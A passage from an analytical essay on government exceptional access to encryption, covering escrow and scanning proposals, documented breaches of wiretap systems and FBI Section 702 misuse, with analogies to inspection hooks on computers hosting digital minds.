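Even if an access system worked perfectly for one country's police, other countries' police would want access too. Neumann and his co-authors call jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle. If a British company's messaging program has users in China, the Chinese government can demand the same access as the British one, and somebody has to decide which governments respect the law enough to receive it. In a current dispute over Canada's Bill C-22, a coalition of privacy groups argues that the bill would let a Canadian minister secretly order a European company to weaken products used across the EU, according to TechRadar's *Digital rights advocates urge EU to step in and save encryption*.

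Jurisdiction may be easier to settle for mind hosts than for messages, because a message can cross several countries in a second while a computer sits in one building under one government. The owner, the digital mind and the people renting the computer could still belong to three different countries, each with a claim to inspect the computer or to keep inspectors out.

The 2015 group ended its paper with about two dozen questions for lawmakers to answer before drafting any mandate. Many concern scope, such as which systems the law would cover, whether people could add their own encryption on top, and how a design could allow secret surveillance of a few suspects without allowing it for everyone. Others concern responsibility, such as who would test the prototypes, whether outsiders could examine the design, and who would pay if a fault exposed every citizen's data. The last few concern what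 would count as failure and whether the law would expire if access proved too costly or too open to abuse.

Almost all of these apply to inspection hooks without much rewording, and Bostrom and Shulman's sketch leaves them open.

### Unlocking a phone in custody

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, drew wide attention in 2018 with a proposal called CLEAR, which covers only locked phones in police possession. When a user first turns on a phone, the phone creates a random unlocking code, encrypts it with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result. The manufacturer keeps the matching private key in a vault, inside a tamper-resistant device that can use the key without revealing it.

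Suppose the police seize Ben's phone and get a court order. An officer makes a special gesture on the screen, and the phone displays its encrypted passcode as a QR code. The officer photographs it and sends the picture to the manufacturer, whose trusted employees decrypt the passcode and send it back. The phone then opens and permanently disables itself by burning out an internal fuse, so that nobody can alter the evidence or return the phone to Ben without his knowing it was opened.

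Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and one of the 2015 authors, calls this "effectively a key escrow system for encrypted phones" in *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie's "Clear" Proposal* (2018). That is accurate, but the design clearly improves on Clipper. Someone who steals the manufacturer's key still needs the phone, so they can't read millions of people's data remotely. The owner will also find out.

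Steven Bellovin, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, attended a meeting at Columbia University where Ozzie presented the idea. He reports in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) that the cryptographer Eran Tromer found a flaw in it there. Suppose a foreign agent has stolen Ana's locked phone. The agent copies the barcode from its screen onto a doctored phone and lets the police seize the doctored phone from a suspect. The police get a valid warrant, the manufacturer decrypts the passcode, and an officer enters it. The doctored phone then sends Ana's passcode to the agent.

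This resembles Frankel and Yung's squeezing attack on Clipper, because neither system ties a request to the right device. The problem might be fixable, for example by making each phone prove its identity to the manufacturer. Bellovin was more struck that well-known cryptographers had seen the scheme earlier and missed the problem.

Ozzie's supporters point out that manufacturers already protect the extremely valuable keys they use to sign software updates. But the unlocking key would be used every day, whereas a signing key is taken out of its vault only occasionally. Ars Technica's *Op-ed* (2018) stresses that the system would have to authenticate about 15,000 police agencies in the United States alone, and that unlocking phones is only a small part of what police want from exceptional access.

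*Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), by Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposes a design that gives up even more speed. In his design, the phone keeps a copy of its passcode in a component that ordinary software can write to but cannot read. An examiner has to connect to the component physically, keep the phone for a set waiting period and obtain a device-specific authorisation from the manufacturer. The physical connection keeps out remote intruders, and the waiting period keeps out someone who borrows the phone for ten minutes. The wait also makes secret searches difficult, because most people would notice if their phone were missing for days.

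Savage's design still relies on hardware resisting an expert who has physical access to it. Experience with phones is discouraging. In 2016, after a legal fight with Apple, the FBI paid a company about $900,000 to unlock the San Bernardino terrorist's iPhone. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel 2026) reports that six months later a Cambridge researcher showed that $100 of equipment was enough. The design also offers little protection from a government that can hold people's phones for as long as it likes, and it does not address messages in transit.

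### A silent participant

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), Ian Levy of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of its parent agency GCHQ, which intercepts communications for the British government, proposed a way to give police access to encrypted messages. It relies on messaging companies' control of the directory of their users' public keys. If Ben buys a tablet, the company adds the tablet's key to the directory, and Ana's phone starts encrypting an extra copy of each message to Ben for the tablet. They suggested that, under a warrant, the company could add a police device in the same way without telling Ana or Ben.

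The proposal avoids several of the older objections. It leaves the encryption unchanged, gives no agency a store of keys, and preserves forward secrecy, because police can read only what people send after the extra device joins. Levy and Robinson also accepted that governments cannot expect to read everything all the time, which is a concession compared with the demands of 1997.

In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and specialists, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, replied in an open letter. They objected mainly that the company would have to deceive its users. Messaging programs normally announce a new participant, and some let two people compare a number computed from their keys to check that nobody else is listening. The company would have to suppress the announcement and falsify or bypass the check. It would also have to put this ability in everyone's program, since it cannot know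 in advance whom the police will suspect. Anyone who gained control of the directory could then add a listener too.

I find that reply less persuasive where it equates a false notification with a broken cipher, since telephone companies have always helped the police to listen without telling the caller. Its security argument is stronger. Apple and WhatsApp have since introduced ways for users to detect false entries in the directory, because a criminal or a spy could use the same trick. A mandate for silent participants would require the companies to weaken this defence, which ordinary users need. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, is still campaigning against silent participants, among other methods, according to *Ein „Kuss“ für Verschlüsselung*.

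### A price on every message

Charles Wright and Mayank Varia's *Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018) proposes a system with no escrow agent. The authorities instead recover a message by solving a mathematical puzzle that is deliberately expensive. The name comes from the part of a car that is built to give way in a crash.

To solve the puzzle for each message, the government would have to guess a key with a limited number of unknown bits. If n bits are unknown, this takes about 2^(n−1) guesses on average. Wright and Varia estimated that designers could set the cost anywhere between $1,000 and $1 million a message. Before recovering any messages, the government would have to solve a much larger puzzle, at a cost of between $100 million and several billion dollars. At $1,000 a message, reading a 500-message conversation would then cost another $500,000. A government could afford to do this to some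 suspects but not to the whole population.

This limit does not depend on officials behaving well, which makes it an attractive answer to mass surveillance. But the puzzle can be solved without a warrant. A rich foreign intelligence service could solve it as easily as the FBI, while a local police force investigating a murder could not afford to. The limit also weakens over time. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a message that costs $1 million to open today will cost about $1,000 in 20 years, and anyone may have kept a recording. The deliberate weakness in TEA1, the police radio cipher, was perhaps expensive to exploit at first but later became cheap.

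Making each inspection of a mind host expensive in the same way would stop a government from routinely reading every digital mind in the country, but it would also make a copy cap unenforceable, because a regulator has to check a great many machines to know the total number of copies.

### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning examines a picture or message on the user's own device, before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted, and leaves the encryption unchanged. Its usual purpose is to find images of child sexual abuse. Service providers can compare uploads with investigators' collections of known images, but they cannot read uploads that are end-to-end encrypted, so the comparison has to happen on the user's device.

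It uses a perceptual hash, a short string computed from an image. The string stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes, compresses or slightly recolours the image. The phone compares the hash of each photo with a list of hashes of known illegal images. In August 2021 Apple announced it would do this for photos uploaded to its cloud service, using a hash called NeuralHash, and would alert its reviewers when an account reached about 30 matches. It dropped the plan the next year.

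*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by ten of the 1997 authors and four others, objected that Apple's system would search everyone without suspicion, including people whom no judge would name in a warrant. A phone also cannot tell whether a hash comes from an abuse image or a banned political leaflet, so changing the list of hashes is enough to change what the system searches for. Apple's answer was to include only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. That would stop one government from quietly adding a leaflet, but not several governments acting together, or one that ordered Apple to use a government-supplied list.

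The authors also warned that putting the scanner on everyone's phone lets attackers study it, and research on the hashes has supported this warning. Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, describes how people can alter an illegal picture so that it no longer matches, or make an innocent-looking picture that does match and send it to someone they want to incriminate. He and his colleagues reported in 2026 that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash, misses its design goals for both missed matches and false matches, and that its hashes reveal information about the original pictures. Microsoft replied that these were known limitations, not a security vulnerability.

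Accidental matches are another problem. Preneel and Diane Leblanc-Albarel estimated how many EU citizens NeuralHash would wrongly report in its first year, assuming everyone took 597 selfies a year and the list held about 18 million images.

| False matches needed before a report | People wrongly reported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 406 million |
| 2 | 304 million |
| 3 | 185 million |
| 5 | 39 million |
| 8 | 1.2 million |
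| 10 | 69,000 |

For a population of about 450 million, these numbers are consistent with an average of roughly 2.3 false matches per person per year, or about one for every 260 selfies. That rate is far too high for a system that acts on a single match. It is much less of a problem for Apple's plan, which had a threshold of 30 matches. If false matches occur independently, the chance that a given person would accumulate 30 in a year is almost zero. They may not be independent, since someone whose face produces one false match may take hundreds of similar pictures. A high threshold also misses offenders who have only a few illegal images, and it does not prevent deliberate framing.

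The dispute continues in Europe. At the start of 2026, Computer Weekly's *Privacy will be under unprecedented attack in 2026* described an EU proposal under which platforms would scan voluntarily. Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* reports that 629 scientists and other specialists signed a letter against extending scanning to end-to-end encrypted messages. The signatories support limiting scans to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. By contrast, Levy and Robinson wrote in a 2022 paper on child safety that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations.

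*SEEK* (2026) proposes another narrow form of access, which would let the authorities search encrypted messages for keywords without getting general access to the messages. It combines homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, and secure two-party computation, in which two parties compute a joint answer without showing each other their inputs. The design is meant to let police search particular messages while the cryptography prevents them from searching everyone's. Like Wright and Varia's puzzles, it builds the limit into the mechanism and so relies less on the good faith of officials. The design is only weeks old, and the history of CLEAR is a reason to wait until other cryptographers have tried to break it.

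### Where the opposing sides found common ground

The National Academies' committee heard presentations from Ozzie and Savage for its 2018 report but did not recommend any scheme or take a position on whether the government should mandate access. It agreed on a list of questions for judging proposals, which cover how well access would work for the police and how it would affect security, privacy, costs and trade. This is a modest result, but it corrects for the one-sidedness of the 1997 report by including the benefits of access.

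The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, brought together another group that included former senior officials and some of the critics of access. In *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), the group rejected two positions as straw men. One was that people should stop looking for any way to give police access to encrypted information, and the other was that police cannot protect the public unless they can get into all of it. The group thought data stored on a phone in police custody was the most promising subject for discussion, and saw little prospect of agreement on messages in transit. It did not endorse a design, even for phones.

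The distinction has a technical basis. The police can seize only a limited number of phones, a judge can name each one, and the owner usually knows that it has been taken. A way into messages in transit can work remotely, secretly and on millions of people at once. The German paper *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025) draws a related distinction based on whether the police can run software on the suspect's device. If they can, they may read the text there before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Otherwise they have only an ordinary wiretap, which collects ciphertext.

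EU governments seem to be moving towards similar limits, at least publicly. The European Commission's security strategy of April 2025 promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026. According to Security.NL's *Minister*, the Dutch justice minister told parliament that "decryption" in the strategy refers to seized phones rather than chat messages. He added that the roadmap would study whether targeted access to encrypted information is feasible, and that such access must remain limited to specific communications, case by case. The Commission's Joint Research Centre and the EU police agency Europol have also assessed what AI and encrypted computing could mean for policing. The Centre's *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026) announced that work in September.

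For mind hosts, the compromise over phones in custody could help an inspector who is looking for abuse. A court could authorise officers to visit one building and open one machine, designed so that remote access is impossible and the owner can be certain when it has been opened. The compromise would barely help a regulator enforcing a copy cap, who needs current information from every mind host at once and so is in much the same position as police who want to monitor messages in transit.

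### No known design, or no possible design

The experts usually state their position more carefully than the common summary, "secure exceptional access is impossible". Abelson and colleagues wrote that, given the state of the art, government-access key recovery is not compatible with "large scale, economical, secure cryptographic systems". This does not rule out a secure system that is small or very expensive, or one made possible by advances in the state of the art. Preneel told an audience in June 2026 that no known solution offers reasonable trade-offs, but nobody has proved that such a solution cannot exist.

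*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) goes further and calls lawful access incompatible with the confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. This is true almost by definition, since lawful access lets in someone other than the users, but it does not show how dangerous that access would be. A system that isn't end-to-end encrypted could still keep out everyone except its users and a court.

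The agreement among experts is impressive, but less independent than a list of reports suggests. All eleven people who signed the 1997 report also signed the 2015 one, and ten of them signed *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They know the subject as well as anybody and may have been right all three times. No government has produced a convincing design in nearly 30 years, despite strong reasons to want one, which is decent evidence that no easy solution exists. The evidence would be stronger if more cryptographers had looked for one, but many of them oppose access on principle.

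The police also have a serious case. Courts have long been able to authorise home searches and telephone wiretaps, and the police can reasonably ask why a change in technology should put some evidence beyond any court's reach. In child abuse cases, the pictures may be the main evidence. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy and security, says investigators are losing ground to criminals because they cannot access data, according to Security.NL.

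The police have not measured the problem well. In 1992 the FBI warned that within three years encryption and other changes might leave at most 40% of its wiretaps intelligible, and perhaps none. That did not happen. It later claimed that it had been unable to open about 7,800 phones in 2017, but that figure was much too high. The San Bernardino phone yielded almost no useful information. European police also broke into EncroChat and Sky ECC, encrypted phone networks that many criminals used, without any law requiring built-in access. These cases show that other methods sometimes work, but not how many investigations fail because those methods don't.

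Abelson and colleagues put the burden of proof on the advocates of access. That seems right for messages, because without access Ana and Ben keep their privacy and the police can still investigate them in other ways. It is less obviously right for mind hosts. If a host might hold a mind that is suffering and cannot call for help, leaving it sealed also puts somebody at risk, so opponents of access would have to justify their position too.

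Reasoning from a design can still establish a good deal. Tromer found one attack on the version of CLEAR he examined, and that was enough to refute it. Any retrospective wiretap conflicts with forward secrecy, whoever builds it, because it has to decrypt past messages. It is also safe to conclude that adding an access route without changing anything else cannot make a system more secure, because every attack that worked before will still work.

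The amount of added risk depends on q, the chance that the access route lets intruders in during a given year. Suppose they already have an independent 5% chance of breaking in by other means. The total is then 1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − q). If q is 0.1%, the total rises to about 5.1%, which many people would accept in return for a real gain in solving murders. If q is 5%, the total is nearly 10%. Studying the blueprint can show that q is above zero and suggest ways to reduce it, but estimating q requires a record of what happened to access systems that people built and used.

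## Break-ins through interception systems already in service

Most of the recorded break-ins through interception systems were in telephone networks, because telephone companies have given the police built-in access for decades. The best-documented case is from Greece, where investigators recovered the intruders' software and the list of people they had tapped.

### The prime minister's telephone

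On 10 March 2005 the head of Vodafone Greece told the prime minister's office that someone had been tapping the prime minister's mobile phone and about 100 others. *The Athens Affair*, by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs what happened from hundreds of pages of testimony to the Greek parliament.

Vodafone's calls passed through switches, which are large computers, made by the Swedish company Ericsson. A lawful wiretap on one of these switches normally involves two programs. An employee who has received a court order enters the number to tap in a management program. A second program, inside the switch, copies the calls and sends the copies to a police line. Each program keeps its own list of taps, so an auditor can compare the two and spot an illegal tap, which appears on the switch's list without a matching request.

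Vodafone received the copying program in early 2003 as part of a general upgrade, but it had never bought the management program. Its switches could therefore tap calls, but the company had no screen that would show a tap and no second list to check. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006), an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars more for the hardware, software and passwords to activate the copying program.

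In early August 2004, a few days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three of the switches. They altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in each switch, adding the equivalent of about 6,500 lines. Their software started the copying program directly and sent the copied calls to mobile phones they had registered for the purpose. It kept the list of tapped numbers in a part of the memory hidden from the rest of the switch. It did not appear when technicians listed the running programs, and it let the intruders turn off the log before they entered a command.

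The people the intruders tapped included the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, Greece's EU commissioner, senior naval staff, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. No one has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders listened to.

The taps ran for nearly seven months. On 24 January 2005 a mistake in the intruders' software update stopped some text messages from being delivered. The switch automatically reported the failure, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into what seemed a minor fault. Ericsson's engineers examined saved copies of the switch's memory, found the list of tapped numbers and warned Vodafone on 4 March. In the meantime, a routine upgrade had wiped the rogue software from one switch without anybody noticing it.

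Vodafone removed the rest within days. This probably alerted the intruders, and the police lost the chance to trace the phones receiving the calls. Much of the other evidence also disappeared. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days, to leave disk space for billing data. That July, Vodafone upgraded two servers and erased their access logs, and it later destroyed the visitors' books under a six-month retention rule. The Greek privacy authority fined the company €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody knew who the intruders were. Help from an insider would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of any.

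Intruders who could write this software might have managed without Ericsson's copying program, but it saved them a good deal of work. Spinellis notes that Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, took the affair as evidence that interception features become attractive targets. Steven Bellovin agreed, but put more emphasis on logging and procedure.

Inspection hooks could easily end up in the same position. A chip maker that sells one product worldwide would probably put the hook in every unit, including those sold in countries with no inspection law. In those countries, computers that run digital minds would have a working hook, and there would be no inspectorate to notice when somebody used it.

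### Finding out who is under surveillance

Google announced in 2010 that hackers had broken into its systems. In 2013, current and former US officials said that the hackers, who were Chinese, had also gained access to a database with years of information about targets of US surveillance. The Japan Times (2013) reported that the database included court orders, some of which might have concerned Chinese agents with Gmail accounts. The hackers apparently wanted to learn which of China's agents the FBI was watching.

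The evidence for this is much thinner than in the Greek case. It comes from unnamed officials, and Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* attributes the story to a single newspaper, The Washington Post. The officials could not say how much the hackers had learned. The published accounts leave out how long the hackers could see the database and how Google found out.

If the story is true, the hackers could benefit without tapping anyone. A spy who learns that the FBI is reading his email can abandon the account, fill it with false information or warn his contacts. An inspectorate for mind hosts would have a similar list of suspect machines. Someone torturing a digital mind might find that list more useful than the inspectors' credentials, because a day's warning would be enough to move or delete the mind.

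### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials link to China's Ministry of State Security. Its targets included American telephone companies, which must by law build networks that can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, jointly said that hackers linked to China had broken into several of these companies. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

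The Salt Typhoon hackers' targets included Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and associates of Kamala Harris, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news service. The number of telecom companies known to be affected later rose to at least nine. The hackers reached the companies' systems for handling wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

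In several cases the hackers got in through old flaws in network equipment, including a Cisco flaw catalogued in 2018 that many companies had still not fixed. They also used passwords stolen in other break-ins. They then moved to more sensitive systems, including, in several networks, those that support court-authorised surveillance, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. The companies found it hard to remove the hackers, partly because many devices kept few logs.

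Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Nextgov/FCW gives two years, whereas ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, dates the break-ins from 2019 to 2024. It also cites a Cisco report that the hackers stayed in one network for three years. Both accounts may be right, since the group did not enter every network at the same time. The FBI and CISA did not explain in their joint statement how the hackers were discovered.

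In Greece the intruders used the copying program to listen to people, but it is less clear what the Salt Typhoon hackers did with the wiretap systems. The FBI and CISA reported the theft of information that was subject to court-ordered requests. They did not say whether it was call records or the calls themselves, or whether the hackers took it from the wiretap systems. Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* mentions stolen "telephone audio intercepts", but does not establish that the hackers used the wiretap systems to make the recordings.

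In 2026 hackers reached FBI records on a network that the bureau uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The FBI began investigating abnormal activity on the network on 17 February, and *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) broke the news in March. *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation.

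Hackers broke into an FBI system through a third party and exposed the telephone numbers of surveillance targets. The FBI classed the break-in as a "major incident" under federal law. Some reports blame China, but Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm a definite link (*Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, 2026). The case matters for escrow because this time the hackers broke into the agency that asks for the wiretaps. A government could therefore take the access system away from careless telephone companies and still be vulnerable to break-ins.

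### Bad security or a dangerous function

Supporters of lawful access can reply that Salt Typhoon was a failure of ordinary telecom security, and that the hackers would have got in even if the networks had no wiretap function. Much of the evidence supports them. The hackers are known to have got in through neglected equipment and stolen passwords. In December 2024, officials said they thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information and were not interested only in surveillance programmes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

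Two disclosures from 2026 also point to general weakness. In August the House of Representatives' committee on China found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and data centre space in the United States, although regulators had barred them from providing telephone services there. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. According to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*, the committee thought that gaps in the rules may have given the hackers a way in, but this does not show that they used it.

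In November EPIC, a privacy group, released a 2022 study of American telephone networks that it had obtained through a lawsuit. CISA had commissioned the study and kept it from the public for four years. The study examines SS7 and Diameter, the protocols that telephone networks use to exchange instructions about calls and subscribers. It concludes that attackers anywhere in the world could readily compromise US networks.

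Senator Ron Wyden argues that if the government had published the study in 2022, Congress could have required better security in time to prevent the hacks. This may be too optimistic. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites two former officials who said the hackers did not get in through SS7, although one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. Fixing the faults the study described might therefore have made little difference. A broader law requiring companies to update their equipment might have helped more.

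So bad security let the hackers in, but the access function affected what they could take. Ordinary calls cross the core of a telephone network unencrypted, and an intruder who gets that far may be able to steal calls and records even without a wiretap system. A wiretap system also exposes a record of whom the courts have allowed the police to watch. An access function would expose much more if it covered end-to-end encrypted messages. An intruder in the network can't read those messages today, but the same kind of break-in could expose them if a law forced companies to build in access.

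The chance that outsiders reach an access system in a given year, which the previous section called q, is roughly the chance that they enter the surrounding network multiplied by the chance that they get from there to the access system. If these are 10% and 50%, q is 5%. Better passwords and prompt updates reduce the first number, and keeping the wiretap system on separate equipment reduces the second. Halving either would reduce q to 2.5%. But a mandate has to work in existing networks, and the hackers' success shows that both numbers were too high in several of the most important ones.

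The government may also weaken or drop the security rules while still requiring companies to provide wiretaps. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, adopted new security requirements after the hacks. Within a year its chairman announced a vote on rolling some of them back, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025). Two senators, Wyden and Warner, asked the government to encourage the commission to keep mandatory minimum standards.

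### Two stolen secrets outside any mandate

Two other incidents concern how hard it is to guard a powerful secret. Neither involved an access mandate, so they are only indirect evidence about key escrow.

Juniper Networks makes firewalls that companies and governments use to send encrypted traffic between their offices. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of one product line. Checkoway and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, compared successive versions of the software to work out what the code did.

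Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. Juniper's firewalls generated them with Dual EC, which came from the NSA and had been made a standard by NIST. Dual EC relies on two constants, P and Q, and anyone who knows a particular secret relation between them can predict its output. Cryptographers suspect that the NSA chose the standard constants so that it would know this relation, though the agency has never admitted it.

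The trick is easier to follow with small numbers, using remainders after division by 23. Suppose Q is 5 and the secret d is 3, so P is 5^3 mod 23 = 10. If the generator's hidden number is 7, it outputs Q^7 mod 23 = 17, and its next hidden number is P^7 mod 23 = 14. An eavesdropper sees only the 17, but if he knows d, he can calculate the next hidden number as 17^3 mod 23 = 14 and predict all later output. The real version uses points on an elliptic curve and leaves out part of each output, which the eavesdropper has to guess.

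Juniper had replaced the standard Q with its own, and it said that a second generator scrambled the output before anyone could see it. Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming error skipped the second generator. In 2012 an intruder changed Juniper's Q to another value. Someone who knew the matching d could then record and decrypt a customer's traffic while the firewall worked as usual. This lasted for about three years, until Juniper noticed the code during an internal review. Because such eavesdropping leaves no trace, no one can say how many customers it exposed.

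The design of Juniper's system already allowed for a backdoor, so the intruder could create one by replacing a single constant, Q. Nobody has shown that the original Q was a backdoor. A similar attack on mind hosts would replace the regulator's key in the firmware with the attacker's. A regulator that used the inspection hook every week would soon notice that its key no longer worked. If nobody used the hook, the change might go unnoticed for years, as it did at Juniper.

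The second secret was a signing key belonging to Microsoft. When someone logs in to an email account, Microsoft's servers issue a token, a small signed file that proves the login, and other servers accept the token if its signature is genuine. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used the stolen key to forge tokens. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel set up to study major incidents, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* the following year.

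Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made its business email service accept the key too. The hackers read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and had access to some accounts for at least six weeks. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier, but it had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after the process caused an outage. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, though neither it nor Microsoft could establish how the hackers obtained the key.

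Supporters of Ray Ozzie's plan for unlocking phones had pointed out that large technology companies already protect extremely valuable keys. Microsoft's loss of one shows that money and expertise do not guarantee a key's safety, but it does not refute the supporters, because a great many other keys have stayed safe as far as anyone knows. An escrow agency would probably have less money and expertise than Microsoft, and foreign intelligence services would want its keys at least as much.

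### Central control and unwatched functions

In all these cases, the hackers gained wide access through a few central points. Three switches were enough to tap the Greek cabinet's phones, and one key opened mailboxes in 22 organisations. These cases fit the 1997 report's warning that stored keys would concentrate risk.

Central control also has advantages. After Salt Typhoon, US officials advised telephone companies to centralise some functions, encrypt more and monitor consistently. One well-run system is easier to monitor than many neglected ones. Central control was dangerous in Greece and at Microsoft because a single point gave access to so much while its owner gave it little attention.

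Several victims also kept poor logs or did not examine useful information they had. Ericsson and Vodafone had data that would have revealed the Greek taps, but nobody examined it until the text messages failed. The State Department, by contrast, had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than most customers received, and its staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert went off in June 2023, within weeks of the start of the theft, and the department told Microsoft about a breach that might otherwise have lasted for years.

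Often nobody was monitoring the access features. Vodafone did not use its copying program, so it had no reason to check whether the program was running. Juniper's customers could not have known that the choice of Q mattered. In an inspection system, emergency features would be the most likely to go unmonitored. A command that halts every mind host in the country might sit unused for decades, and few people would know it well enough to recognise misuse.

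Some precautions are fairly cheap. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that an intruder who controls the switch cannot also rewrite the record. They also point out that a statistical study of Vodafone's call records might have revealed the link between the tapped phones and the phones that received the copies. A regulator of mind hosts could similarly compare the inspections that courts had approved with those that the machines recorded, and require an explanation for any inspection without a matching approval. This would work only if the machines' records were accurate, and intruders could tamper with them, as they did with the switch's records in Greece.

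### How often it happens

These cases prove that outsiders can get into access systems, but we can't tell from them how often it happens, and far more wiretaps seem to go well. The US courts' annual *Wiretap Report* lists 3,225 authorised wiretaps in 2019, excluding foreign intelligence surveillance. That is close to the total in the report that Blaze used. At about 3,000 a year, there would have been some 60,000 criminal wiretaps in 20 years, and very few break-ins are publicly known.

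However, the break-in rate is better measured per system per year than per wiretap, because a single break-in can expose every wiretap that a system is handling. Calculating that rate requires the total number of years that all access systems have been in service, which no government publishes.

The record looks worse if each system is counted separately. US officials listed nine companies after the Salt Typhoon hacks, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, the country's three largest mobile carriers. These should not count as nine independent failures, because one group carried out the whole campaign and may have reused its methods. It is also unclear whether the hackers reached the wiretap system at every company.

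Undetected break-ins could make the true risk much higher than an estimate based on known cases. Suppose that 100 access systems run for 20 years each, and that investigators discover ten break-ins. That is ten break-ins in 2,000 system-years, or 0.5% a year, which gives each system about a 10% chance of at least one break-in over its 20 years. If investigators discover only one break-in in four, the true rate is 2% a year and the chance is about 33%. These numbers are invented, because no one knows what share of break-ins goes undetected.

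There is reason to think that the number of undetected or unannounced break-ins is large. The Greek intruders gave themselves away by a mistake, and Juniper took about three years to find the change to its software. Victims who find a break-in may not announce it. Reid and colleagues note that breaches of the FBI's systems rarely become public. A company's statement that it has never had a break-in is weak evidence if the company keeps its logs for only five days.

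The known cases are also biased in the other direction, toward overstating the risk, because journalists write about the systems that fail. These few examples span two decades and companies that operate all over the world. A small telephone company may have run its wiretaps safely the whole time, and nobody would have had reason to mention it.

The record is probably most informative about large systems that foreign intelligence services want to get into. A government planning such a system would be unwise to assume a q much below a few per cent a year, and should expect at least one successful break-in over the system's life. Inspection hooks in computers that run digital minds would belong in this group if, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, such minds came to make up much of a country's wealth.

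## Official misuse, widening purposes and secret orders

Misuse by officials and the expansion of powers to new purposes are better documented than break-ins, because auditors check searches, statutes list the purposes a power may serve, and courts hear complaints. The record also covers what happened afterwards, so we can ask in each case whether anyone fixed the problem.

### Searching for Americans

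Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The agencies collect messages from hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme once a year, but not each target.

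Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners also end up in the database. Under the rules in force in 2020, an FBI employee could search it for an American by name, without a warrant, if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The employee's position was close to that of an official with an escrowed key, because the government already had the messages and only a rule about when to look protected the people who wrote them.

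The FBI broke that rule on a large scale. In an April 2022 opinion, published by the government 13 months later, the court described more than 278,000 improper searches, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. The bureau had searched for information about people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd. One analyst ran a search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the names or other search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify it. A letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, says the FBI also searched for information about members of Congress, journalists and political commentators.

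Much of this was probably carelessness. The FBI's software searched the Section 702 data unless employees opted out, so some searched it without meaning to. In 2021 and early 2022 the bureau reversed that default, made a lawyer approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and required a written reason before anyone read the results of a search for an American. Congress wrote many of these changes into law in 2024.

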